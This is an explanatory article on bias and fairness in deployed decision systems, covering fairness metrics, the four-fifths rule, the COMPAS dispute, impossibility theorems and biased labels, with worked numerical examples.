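# Bias and fairness in deployed AI systems, and why new biases emerge over time

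## How a deployed system decides about people and how its fairness is measured

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system systematically treats some people or groups unfairly. Employers use computer systems to rank job applicants, banks to set credit limits, courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again, and hospitals to choose patients for extra care. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to produce text from very large collections of writing, and they now describe and assess people too. A system is deployed once an organisation uses it on real people rather than on stored test data.

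The debate over what makes such a system fair is older than the technology. In the United States, it flourished in the 1960s and 1970s, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and centered on tests for jobs and schools. It had mostly died down by the end of the 1970s, leaving several competing definitions of fairness and no agreed way to choose among them. It revived around 2016, when journalists and computer scientists began to examine the software that courts used, and some of the old definitions came back under new names.

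*Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996) defines a biased technology as one that discriminates against certain people both systematically and unfairly. Discrimination is unfair if it denies people a good, or assigns them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. By this definition, a program that underestimates everyone's income by a tenth is inaccurate but not biased. A single unjust rejection that follows no pattern is not bias either. "Unreasonable" is the difficult word in the definition, and most fairness measures are attempts to replace it with something that can be counted.

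### One decision, from record to consequence

Suppose a call centre receives several thousand job applications a year and uses software to screen them. The software's developer starts with records of past employees, which include their application forms, their test results, and how well they later did the job. From these records the developer picks a label, the recorded outcome that the system will learn to predict. Say the label is 1 if a supervisor rated the employee "good" after a year, and 0 otherwise. In training, a computer adjusts a formula (the model) until its output, given only the application data, comes as close as possible to the past employees' labels.

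When a new application arrives, the model gives it a score, for instance 0.63, which the company reads as a 63% chance that the applicant would earn a good rating. The company has set its threshold at 0.60, so the software puts the applicant on the interview list; a score of 0.59 would have led to a rejection letter. A recruiter then works through the list, perhaps in order of score, and may skip someone on it or add someone who scored below the threshold. If the applicant is hired, a supervisor rates them a year later, and that rating is added to the records used to train the next version of the model.

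Bias can enter at any of these points. The records cover only people the company hired, and they may include very few members of some groups. The supervisor's rating may misstate how well somebody works. A postcode or a gap in employment can serve as a proxy, a measurable feature that stands in for another, such as race or motherhood, so race and sex can still affect the decision after they are removed from the form. Training minimizes the average error, which depends mostly on the largest group, so the formula may fit a small group badly. Recruiters can add their own bias by following the score when it agrees with their prejudices and overriding it when it does not. Rejected applicants never receive a supervisor's rating, so the company does not find out which of them would have worked well.

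Changing the threshold can create or hide a gap between groups even when the scores stay the same. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), researchers had a language model rate job candidates from 1 to 5, then counted candidates as selected at cut-offs of 3, 4 and 5 in turn. At a cut-off of 3, they found near parity between the sexes and between racial groups. But only about 5% of candidates were rated below 3, so nearly everyone passed and there was little room for a gap to appear.

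### Pre-existing, technical and emergent bias

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum classified biases in computer systems by their source, and their scheme is still in use. Birhane's 2026 entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places the scheme at the time when algorithmic bias was becoming an academic field.

Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that exist independently of the technology and usually before it. It may come from society at large or from one designer, and it can enter a system despite good intentions. Friedman and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which software designers unknowingly wrote educational programs that suited boys better than girls. In the call centre, a supervisor's dislike of a certain accent would be pre-existing bias, which the model would then learn from the label.

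Technical bias arises from the way designers solve technical problems. For example, the layout and long written instructions of a punch-card voting system led less educated voters to spoil their ballots. Technical bias can also arise when designers put human matters into a form a computer can process, by turning qualities into numbers or continuous quantities into discrete categories. The call centre's label does this by reducing a year of somebody's work to a 1 or a 0.

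Emergent bias arises only in use, typically some time after the design is complete, when knowledge, users or cultural values have changed. Friedman and colleagues describe American educational software that teaches through competitive games. The software is fine in the classrooms it was designed for, but the same code puts pupils at a disadvantage if their culture prizes cooperation and shuns competition. The call centre's model could become biased in the same way if the company began to recruit in a country with different schools and different kinds of CV.

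Friedman and colleagues hold that it is almost always possible to identify pre-existing and technical bias when a system is designed or introduced. Emergent bias arises only later, so even a careful test before launch will miss it. The researchers advised designers to state which users and settings a system is meant for, so that later users are warned when those change, and to keep a running record of biases, as programmers do for bugs.

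The distinction between pre-existing and emergent bias dates from a time when people typically worried about screen layouts or typefaces, and it fits systems that learn from data imperfectly. When a model trains on records that an earlier model helped to produce, the earlier model's emergent bias becomes pre-existing bias in the new model's data. The distinction is still useful because it separates bias that a developer could have found before deployment from bias that can be found only by observing the running system.

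### The measures

Auditors use four variables to measure whether a system treats groups differently: a person's group A, the true outcome Y (1 or 0), the score S, and the decision Ŷ, which is 1 if the system selects or flags the person. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the system selects or flags. The group's base rate, P(Y = 1 | A = a), is the share of its members whose true outcome is 1. In practice, auditors have to use the recorded label for Y, which can differ from the true outcome.

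*Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) illustrates the definitions with a small lending example. An orange group has 60 applicants, of whom 40 would repay a loan on time. The model approves 28 of those 40 and 8 of the 20 who would default. A blue group has 40 applicants, of whom 20 would repay on time. The model approves 8 of those 20 and 4 of the 20 who would default.

Demographic parity holds when the selection rate is the same in every group:

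P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Here the model approves 60% of orange applicants (36 of 60) and 30% of blue applicants (12 of 40), so it fails demographic parity, also called statistical parity or group fairness.

Equalized odds compares people who have the same true outcome. It requires equal true positive rates (the share selected among people for whom the outcome is true) and also equal false positive rates (the share selected among people for whom it is false):

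P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

The true positive rate is 28 of 40, or 70%, in the orange group and 8 of 20, or 40%, in the blue group. The false positive rates are 40% and 20%. Both differences favour the orange group, since a larger share of its good payers and a larger share of its defaulters get loans. Equal opportunity is a weaker requirement, under which only the true positive rates (the case y = 1) must match. A lender could meet it and still approve a much larger share of defaulters in one group than in the other.

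Predictive parity starts from the decision and looks back at the outcome. It requires the same positive predictive value, the share of selected people for whom the outcome is true:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

Of the 36 orange borrowers, 28 (78%) repay, compared with 8 of the 12 blue borrowers (67%), so the groups are unequal on this measure too. The true positive rates suggest that blue applicants faced the harder test, but a loan officer who looked only at repayments would see that blue borrowers default more often and might conclude that the bank had been too easy on them.

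Calibration applies to scores, before any threshold. A system is calibrated if, among people with the same score, the outcome occurs as often as the score indicates, in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and every group a

Under strict calibration, 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 should repay, whether they are orange or blue. Garg and colleagues distinguish this from a looser version, also called calibration in many papers, which requires only that people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups. If 60% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay in each group, the score meets only the looser version, but relabelling 0.7 as 0.6 makes it meet the strict one. Equalized odds also has a version for scores, called balance. Balance for the positive class requires that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and balance for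 the negative class requires the same for people who would default.

### The four-fifths rule

US employment practice uses a looser version of demographic parity, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), the agencies will generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. The first rate divided by the second is the impact ratio. In the lending example it would be 30% divided by 60%, or 0.5, well under the 0.8 threshold.

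A ratio alone can mislead when numbers are small, so the rule comes with a test of statistical significance, which works in both directions. A gap larger than the rule allows may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not significant. A smaller gap may count after all if it is significant in statistical and in practical terms. The regulation names no particular test. A common choice divides the difference between the two selection rates by the size of the difference that chance would typically produce:

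z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. Analysts usually call a gap significant if z is beyond about 1.96, because two groups with the same underlying chance of selection would show a gap that large less than one time in twenty. Suppose an employer takes 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The impact ratio is 0.6, but z is only 0.9, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 100,000 applicants of each sex and selection rates of 50% and 48%, the ratio is 0.96, well above 0.8, but z is close to 9. This gap is almost certainly not due to chance, but a significance test can't determine whether two percentage points matter. In the strict sense, adverse impact requires both an impact ratio below 0.8 and a significant difference.

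The result also depends on which decisions an auditor counts. Under the Guidelines, the agencies look at the whole selection process and usually don't examine its components if the total shows no adverse impact. A scoring model with unequal results for different groups can therefore pass if later interviews even out the totals. Pooling jobs can also hide a gap. A firm might hire 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for another. Each job then has an impact ratio of 0.6, against women in the first and against men in the second, but the firm's overall ratio is exactly 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), a study of job applications that went through the assessment company pymetrics, therefore reports impact ratios by gender for each of 1,746 positions as well as the overall figures.

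The rule's legal standing has become uncertain. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), which covers how the employment part of the Civil Rights Act may apply to selection tools that use AI, still took the rule as the starting point for software. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, calls the Guidelines unconstitutional. It argues mainly that they create liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, and so press employers into decisions based on race. The opinion acknowledged that the Guidelines were still in effect. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC then planned to rescind its part of them, with a final rule due in November 2026 and in force from January 2027. Researchers continue to use the impact ratio as a measure regardless of its legal status.

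### Two groups and one rule

Fairness measures can give conflicting results even when a system makes errors at the same rates for every group. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to the call centre. The base rate, meaning the share of applicants who would do the job well, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the system selects 80% of the people who would do well and 20% of those who would not.

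| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would do the job well | 500 | 200 |
| Selected among these (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Would not do it well | 500 | 800 |
| Selected among these (20%) | 100 | 160 |
| All selected | 500 | 320 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 50% |

The system satisfies equalized odds exactly, but not demographic parity or predictive parity. Its selection rates for the two groups are 50% and 32%, and its positive predictive values are 80% and 50%. The impact ratio is 0.64, which is below the four-fifths threshold, and the difference in selection rates is statistically significant (z is about 8), so this is adverse impact in the strict sense.

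Two formulas, which Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, use to study changing populations, show where the differences come from. Write π for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. Then:

selection rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR

positive predictive value = π × TPR / selection rate

Group A's selection rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50, and its positive predictive value is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. Group B's selection rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and its positive predictive value is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.50. The two groups have the same error rates and differ only in π. Group B has four unsuitable applicants for every suitable one, so selecting 20% of the unsuitable applicants yields as many people as selecting 80% of the suitable ones.

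Better prediction would not close the gap in selection rates. A perfect system would select all 500 suitable people from group A and all 200 from group B. The selection rates would be 50% and 20%, and the impact ratio would be 0.4, worse than the flawed system's 0.64. Garg and colleagues point out that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. A supporter of demographic parity may answer that the base rates are the problem, because they reflect unequal schooling or a supervisor's prejudice, and that a system that reproduces them perfectly passes the injustice on. This disagreement can't be settled from the table, because the 50% and 20% base rates are assumed in it.

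The numbers also mean something different when selection is a burden. Suppose the same system is used to look for benefit fraud, and the fraud rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. An innocent person has the same 20% chance of being investigated in either group, as equalized odds requires. But investigators would investigate 160 innocent people in group B and 100 in group A, and half of the people they investigated in group B would be innocent. A flag alone would therefore be weaker evidence of fraud in group B than in group A.

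### What each measure requires and what it answers

To calculate any of these measures, an auditor needs to know each person's group and the system's decision about them. For every measure except demographic parity and the four-fifths rule, the auditor also needs to know each person's true outcome.

| Measure | Data required besides group | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Decisions | Do the groups receive the benefit or burden equally often? |
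| Four-fifths rule | Decisions, in numbers large enough to test | Is the gap in selection big enough to call for a justification? |
| Equal opportunity | Decisions, and outcomes that identify all suitable people, selected or not | Does a suitable person have the same chance in each group? |
| Equalized odds | Decisions and outcomes for everybody | Do people with the same true outcome have the same chance, whatever their group? |
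| Predictive parity | Outcomes for selected people | Does being selected mean the same thing in each group? |
| Calibration | Scores and outcomes | Does a given score mean the same thing in each group? |

In hiring and lending, the fairness measures closest to the intuitive idea of merit are the hardest to check. An employer can compute selection rates as soon as it notifies applicants of its decisions. It can check predictive parity only after a year, once supervisors have rated the new staff. It may never be able to compute equalized odds, which depends on how rejected applicants would have done, unless it hires some people from below the threshold as an experiment. Lenders have the same difficulty with refused loans. The problem is often milder in medicine, because an illness that the software missed may appear later.

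Selection rates are easy to compare, but they don't show whether a system favours one group or that group's candidates are stronger. In the 2024 experiment with the language model, women and members of racial minorities received higher ratings than other candidates. The model may have favoured them, or, as the researchers noted, they may have been the better candidates in that pool.

All of these measures compare groups, but a rejected applicant may object to how the system treated them as an individual. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness*. It requires a system to treat similar people similarly, so the difference in treatment between two applicants must not exceed the difference between the applicants themselves. The result depends on who defines similarity and for which task. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about a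 person would have been the same had they belonged to another group. This is a causal claim, so the analyst has to say what else would have changed with the person's sex or race, which might include their school, first job and postcode. Auditors often use a rough substitute, changing only the name on an application and comparing the two scores. This test can detect an effect of the name, but not how belonging to a group had already affected the rest of the person's CV.

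## Why fairness measures conflict with one another

### The COMPAS dispute

In the call-centre example, one system satisfied equalized odds and failed predictive parity. In 2016, a public dispute arose over a real system that did the opposite, satisfying predictive parity and failing equalized odds. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe (since renamed Equivant), scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 without using race as an input. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial.

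ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out how the news organisation obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. It treated a medium or high score as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. These are its counts for the Black and white defendants it could follow for two years:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
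|---|---|---|
| All | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Flagged among these | 1,369 | 505 |
| No new arrest | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Flagged among these | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. The false negative rate was higher for white defendants, since 48% of those who were arrested again had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

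Northpointe replied that the right comparison was among flagged defendants, where the rates of new arrest were similar. The gap of 4 percentage points in the table is at the edge of statistical significance and is in the opposite direction, since flagged Black defendants were arrested again slightly more often than flagged white defendants. A response by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp found that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the claims on the same data and found both sides right. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at the cut-offs in dispute, and its error rates were unequal at all cut-offs.

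Critics also objected to how ProPublica handled the data. Some thought its cut-off was too low, but the gap in error rates remained at a higher cut-off. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake with screening dates that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

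### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that the two findings were connected by arithmetic. Take a group of N people with base rate π. The system correctly flags N × π × TPR of them and wrongly flags N × (1 − π) × FPR. The positive predictive value (PPV) fixes the ratio between these two numbers: for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If 80% of flags are correct, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Therefore

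N × (1 − π) × FPR = N × π × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing both sides by N × (1 − π) gives

FPR = π/(1 − π) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The equation holds for any yes-or-no decision, whether a person or an algorithm makes it. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the PPV is 100%, which means there are no false positives.

At the call centre, the base rates were 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Suppose the company wants a predictive value of 80% and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. Group A's false positive rate must then be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and group B's must be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. The company would select 400 suitable and 100 unsuitable applicants from group A, and 160 suitable and 40 unsuitable applicants from group B. An unsuitable applicant from group A would be four times as likely to get an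 interview as one from group B. If the system instead selected people for fraud investigations, an innocent member of group A would be four times as likely to be investigated as one from group B.

The COMPAS counts fit the same equation. For Black defendants it gives 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448, and for white defendants 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235. Because the equation includes the base rate, a system can also lose parity when the base rate changes, even if the model stays the same, as discussed in a later section.

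Chouldechova lists three ways to trade one inequality for another. A developer can keep the predictive values and false positive rates equal and let the false negative rates differ. For COMPAS, this would have meant raising the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to around 70%. In the call-centre example, bringing group A's false positive rate down to 5% would cut its true positive rate from 80% to 20%. A second option is to equalize the false negative rates and let the false positive rates differ. The third is to equalize both error rates and let the predictive values differ, which she considers preferable in at least some cases. One way to do this is to set a different cut-off for each group.

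### The same conflict for scores

A court or a bank may use the score itself, without a fixed cut-off. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a corresponding theorem for this case. A score can be calibrated within each group and also satisfy both kinds of balance only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

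The proof is short. Let x be the average score of unsuitable people and y the average score of suitable people. Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration requires the scores in a group to add up to the number of suitable people in it, because among people with a score of 0.7, 70% are suitable, and likewise at every other score. Per person, this means

(1 − π)x + πy = π

For group A, with π = 0.5, the equation simplifies to x + y = 1. For group B, with π = 0.2, it becomes 4x + y = 1. Subtracting the first from the second gives 3x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Every unsuitable person must score 0 and every suitable person 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. One solution gives everybody the base rate as a score, which meets all three fairness conditions but doesn't help anyone choose among people.

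The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of judges who estimate risk by hand. Researchers knew of this conflict long before COMPAS. According to *Fairness in machine learning* (Long, 2020), the psychologists Hunter and Schmidt observed in 1976, in work on testing, that roughly these two definitions of fairness "almost invariably conflict".

### How much the theorems rule out

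Few regulators or companies would insist on exact equality, but Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The permitted departure from these two special cases shrinks to zero as the permitted gap in the fairness conditions shrinks to zero, but it can be much larger than that gap.

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) tried to keep calibration while relaxing the other fairness conditions. They found that a calibrated score can also satisfy one condition on errors, such as equal average scores for suitable people in each group, but cannot satisfy two different ones unless it is perfect. Similarly, a score that comes close to satisfying calibration and two such conditions must be close to perfect. Even to satisfy one, the developer has to make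 the score less accurate for the better-served group if nobody can improve it for the other group. The best way to do this is to pick some people in the better-served group at random and replace their scores with the group's average.

Suppose suitable applicants average 0.60 in group A and 0.55 in group B. To lower group A's average to 0.55, the company would have to give a random half of the group a score of 0.50, whatever was in their applications. The scores would remain calibrated, but the average for unsuitable applicants in group A would rise from 0.40 to 0.45. In group B that average is only about 0.11, so the gap between the groups' unsuitable applicants would widen. Pleiss and colleagues saw the same side effect in income data, where matching one error rate between men and women increased the difference in the other. Their method failed on COMPAS because matching the false positive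 rates would have required making white defendants' scores less informative than giving all white defendants the same average score.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, are more optimistic. They allowed gaps of up to 5 percentage points between groups in the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the predictive value. They then used a computer to search five real datasets, covering school tests, loans, diabetes and US census data, for selections of people that met all three limits. The search found one for 29 of the 32 combinations of outcome and group. Base rates did not have to be close. For travel times in New York, they differed by about 21 points between racial groups, yet the limits could be met when selecting anywhere from 5% to 55% of the people in the data. Low base rates made the task harder. For one Ukrainian school test, the rates were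 only 4% for girls and 11% for boys, and the limits could not be met at any selection size.

The search had access to the true outcomes, so it shows that fair selections exist, but not that anyone could train a model to find them. The 5-point tolerance can also hide a large relative difference. With predictive values of 80% and true positive rates of 25% in both groups, the call centre's false positive rates would be about 6.3% in group A and 1.6% in group B. The gap is under 5 points, so the system would pass, but an unsuitable applicant from group A would be about four times as likely to be selected. A short list usually keeps the false positive rates low, and low rates can only differ by a few points. Bell and colleagues instead attribute the advantage of short lists to the higher predictive value that comes from selecting only the top scorers. Both effects probably contribute, so an auditor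 should check the ratio between the false positive rates as well as the difference.

The theorems leave another way to achieve both calibration and equal error rates, because calibration concerns scores and error rates concern decisions. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, required the scores to be calibrated but required equal error rates only for the decisions made by applying one cut-off to everyone. Both requirements can be met if, in each group, the share of suitable people is at least as high as the cut-off among those selected and below it among those rejected.

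The first version of the call-centre system had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. Among selected applicants, 80% were suitable in group A and 50% in group B. Among rejected applicants, 20% were suitable in group A and about 6% in group B. The company could use these shares as scores, giving group A's applicants 0.80 or 0.20 and group B's 0.50 or 0.06. These scores are calibrated, and a cut-off of 0.40 produces equal error rates, but the predictive values still differ, as Chouldechova's equation implies. At the call centre's actual threshold of 0.60, the scores would exclude everybody in group B, and the error rates would no longer be equal. To have both calibrated scores and equal error rates at 0.60, the company would need a system whose true positive rate was at least six times its false positive rate, rather than four times as it is here.

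Reich and Vijaykumar adjusted the COMPAS scores in this way, with a cut-off of 0.54, and removed the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues had found the two goals irreconcilable on COMPAS, but they constrained average scores over the whole range, whereas Reich and Vijaykumar constrained a single yes-or-no decision. The adjustment requires data on each person's group, and it randomly changes some scores.

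*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of criteria can certify a system as fair. The proof represents the difference between two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, and the system passes if that length is zero. Because a finite list covers only finitely many directions, a nonzero arrow can be at right angles to all of them and pass every test. The system would then fail a further criterion measured along the arrow itself. For example, two groups can have equal shares of applicants above scores of 0.5 and 0.7 but unequal shares above 0.6. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one applies even when base rates are equal.

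However, it depends on a very broad idea of unfairness, in which any difference between the groups' data counts. Many people would see nothing unfair in, say, a difference in how far applicants live from the office. The list of further violations also isn't necessarily long in practice. When Matsui Smola and Smola applied the mathematically best criteria to the COMPAS data, the remaining difference was too small to measure after two criteria.

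Their second result is more useful to a developer because it puts a price on fairness. For a yes-or-no decision, in each group,

|TPR − FPR| ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates

where the larger gap in error rates is the bigger of the differences in TPR and in FPR. The left side measures how well the decision separates suitable from unsuitable people. In the call-centre system with equal error rates, it is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The right side is (0.18 + 0)/0.30, also 0.6, so that system is already at the limit. If the company wanted to cut the gap in selection rates from 18 points to 6 and keep the error rates equal, TPR − FPR could be at most 0.2. It would be giving up two thirds of the system's ability to tell applicants apart.

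### Which measure matters

When fairness measures conflict, someone has to decide which of them fairness requires. Long argues that it does not require equal false positive rates. He imagines a caving trip whose organisers must exclude anyone over six feet tall but can only measure people's strides. They exclude everyone whose stride is over a certain length, and a given stride indicates the same chance of being too tall for a man as for a woman. Men are taller on average, so more of them are near the limit. In Long's example, the organisers wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women who would have fitted and 40 of the 80 men, so the false positive rates are 20% and 50%. Yet they treat men and women with the same stride identically. To equalise the rates, they would have to exclude some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

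Long argues that any decision under uncertainty exposes people to the risk of a mistake, and that a procedure is fair if it gives their interests appropriate weight. The procedure weighs those interests through its threshold, the level of risk at which the decision-maker acts. He holds that once the thresholds are appropriate, fairness requires calibration, and equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. He gives a variation on the COMPAS case in which a high score earns the defendant a cash payment. Equalizing false positive rates would then require Black defendants to score higher than white defendants to receive the money.

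The argument for equal error rates begins with the people harmed by errors. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if people who will not reoffend get higher scores in one group than in another, they have done nothing to warrant the difference. Chouldechova applies this to punishment. If a court jails everyone who is flagged and nobody else, the false positive rate is the chance of jail for people who would not reoffend. On ProPublica's figures, that chance is 1.9 times as high for Black defendants. Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the gap. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were still about 1.7 times as high for Black defendants after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

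Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, review another argument for judging fairness by error rates. It holds that predictive accuracy concerns what to believe about people, not how to act, and that what matters for action is how a system weighs false positives against false negatives. In Broward County there were about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants, and about 0.8 among white defendants. This makes it look as though the county considered wrongly detaining a Black defendant less serious than wrongly detaining a white one. Long would answer that the county used the same cut-off for both groups, and that the ratios differ because the base rates do.

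Long's answer is convincing for the caving trip, where a tape measure could settle who was too tall. It is weaker for COMPAS, because courts record arrests, not offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, a score that is calibrated for arrests may be miscalibrated for offending, and the measured error rates may also be wrong. Long acknowledges the problem with arrest data, and he does not claim that using COMPAS is fair. A gap in false positive rates shows which group's innocent people are flagged more often, though it does not prove that the score overstates that group's risk. A court should know about such a gap before it attaches a penalty to a flag.

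Calibration is useful in practice because if a score of 7 means a higher risk for one group than for another, a judge who knows this has a reason to take race into account when reading it. But calibration alone offers little protection. The call centre could ignore the applications from group B and give every applicant in the group a score of 0.20, the group's base rate. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, but none of the 200 suitable people in group B would reach the threshold of 0.60.

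Loi and Heitz conclude that fairness requires calibration in some uses and not in others. They rely on a philosophical account of discrimination in which, roughly, a practice wrongs a group only if it leaves its members worse off than others. In one of their examples, a recommendation system's miscalibrated scores leave one group worse off. In another, a decision-maker uses miscalibrated scores with equal error rates, and no group is worse off. Advocates of either calibration or equal error rates therefore can't use one example in which their measure clearly matters to establish that it matters everywhere. An agency has to choose and defend a measure for each use, as Amsterdam did for a model meant to detect welfare fraud.

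### When fairness costs accuracy

A fairness constraint limits which models a developer can choose. Measured accuracy falls unless the most accurate model already meets the constraint, and the size of the drop depends on the constraint and the data.

Demographic parity makes a good predictor less accurate when base rates differ. A perfect system at the call centre would select 500 people from group A and 200 from group B. Suppose the company requires the same selection rate for both, somewhere between 20% and 50%. Each percentage point below 50% means rejecting ten suitable people from group A, and each point above 20% means selecting ten unsuitable people from group B. Any rate in that range produces 300 mistakes among 2,000 applicants, so accuracy drops from 100% to 85%.

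Equalized odds and equal opportunity permit perfect prediction, so their cost comes from the system's imperfections. Reich and Vijaykumar measured it in a simulated lending problem. They used a US survey with over 1,800 variables to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later, and compared people with and without education beyond secondary school:

| Method | Lender's loss | True positive rate, more educated | True positive rate, less educated |
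|---|---|---|---|
| All variables, most accurate | 0.517 | 79.5% | 66.1% |
| All variables, equal true positive rates | 0.532 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Sensitive variables left out | 0.591 | 60.3% | 51.8% |

Treating good payers in both groups equally raised the lender's loss by about 3% and lowered the more educated group's chance of a loan. Also requiring calibration did not increase the loss further. The common practice of leaving out sensitive variables raised the loss by 14%, reduced both groups' chances of a loan and left a gap between them. This hurt both the lender and its good customers because the system had less information to identify who would repay.

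The trade-off can also be close to zero. Bell and colleagues describe work by Rodolfa and co-authors on four public-policy problems, in which equalizing false negative rates did not reduce predictive value. Rodolfa's team attributed this to limited resources, since an agency that can help only a few people needs a good short list, and there may be many equally good lists to choose from.

All of these losses are measured against the recorded label. If the label is biased, a change that lowers measured accuracy can raise real accuracy. Suppose that half of the applicants in each group at the call centre would do the job well, but supervisors give a "good" rating to all 500 good workers in group A and only 200 of the 500 in group B. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 20%, as before. A system that predicts the ratings perfectly has a measured accuracy of 100%, but it rejects 300 good workers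 from group B, so its real accuracy is 85%. A system that selects all 500 good workers from each group has a real accuracy of 100%, but its measured accuracy is 85%.

But a parity rule only sets how many people the company selects from group B, and the benefit depends on whom it adds. If the company filled the 300 extra places at random from the 800 people in group B with poor ratings, it would pick about 112 good workers and 188 bad ones, and its total mistakes would rise from 300 to about 375. Real accuracy improves only if more than half of the added people are good workers. The company cannot tell this from the supervisors' ratings, so it would need other evidence, such as sales figures or a trial period.

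## How bias enters through labels, samples and proxies

### Labels that misstate the outcome

The supervisors' ratings in the last example missed many good workers in one group. Any record that depends on someone noticing, reporting or paying for an outcome can have the same problem. Arrest records do, and so do an insurer's files, which list treatments rather than illnesses. If people notice, report or pay for the outcome more often in one group than in another, the label is biased, and a model that predicts the label accurately will reproduce that bias.

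Suppose an agency pays benefits to 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 100 people in each group break a rule. Inspectors visit group A more often, so they detect 60% of the violations there and only 30% in group B. The agency's records then show violation rates of 6% and 3%. Suppose also that a model predicts these records perfectly:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who broke the rule | 100 | 100 |
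| Recorded, and flagged by the model | 60 | 30 |
| True positive rate, measured on the records | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, measured on real violations | 60% | 30% |
| Violators among people not flagged | 40 of 940 (4.3%) | 70 of 970 (7.2%) |

The model makes no mistakes when judged against the agency's records, so it passes equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration. Only demographic parity would show a difference, because the model selects 6% of group A and 3% of the other group. But the agency could answer that group A breaks the rule twice as often, and its records would support that claim.

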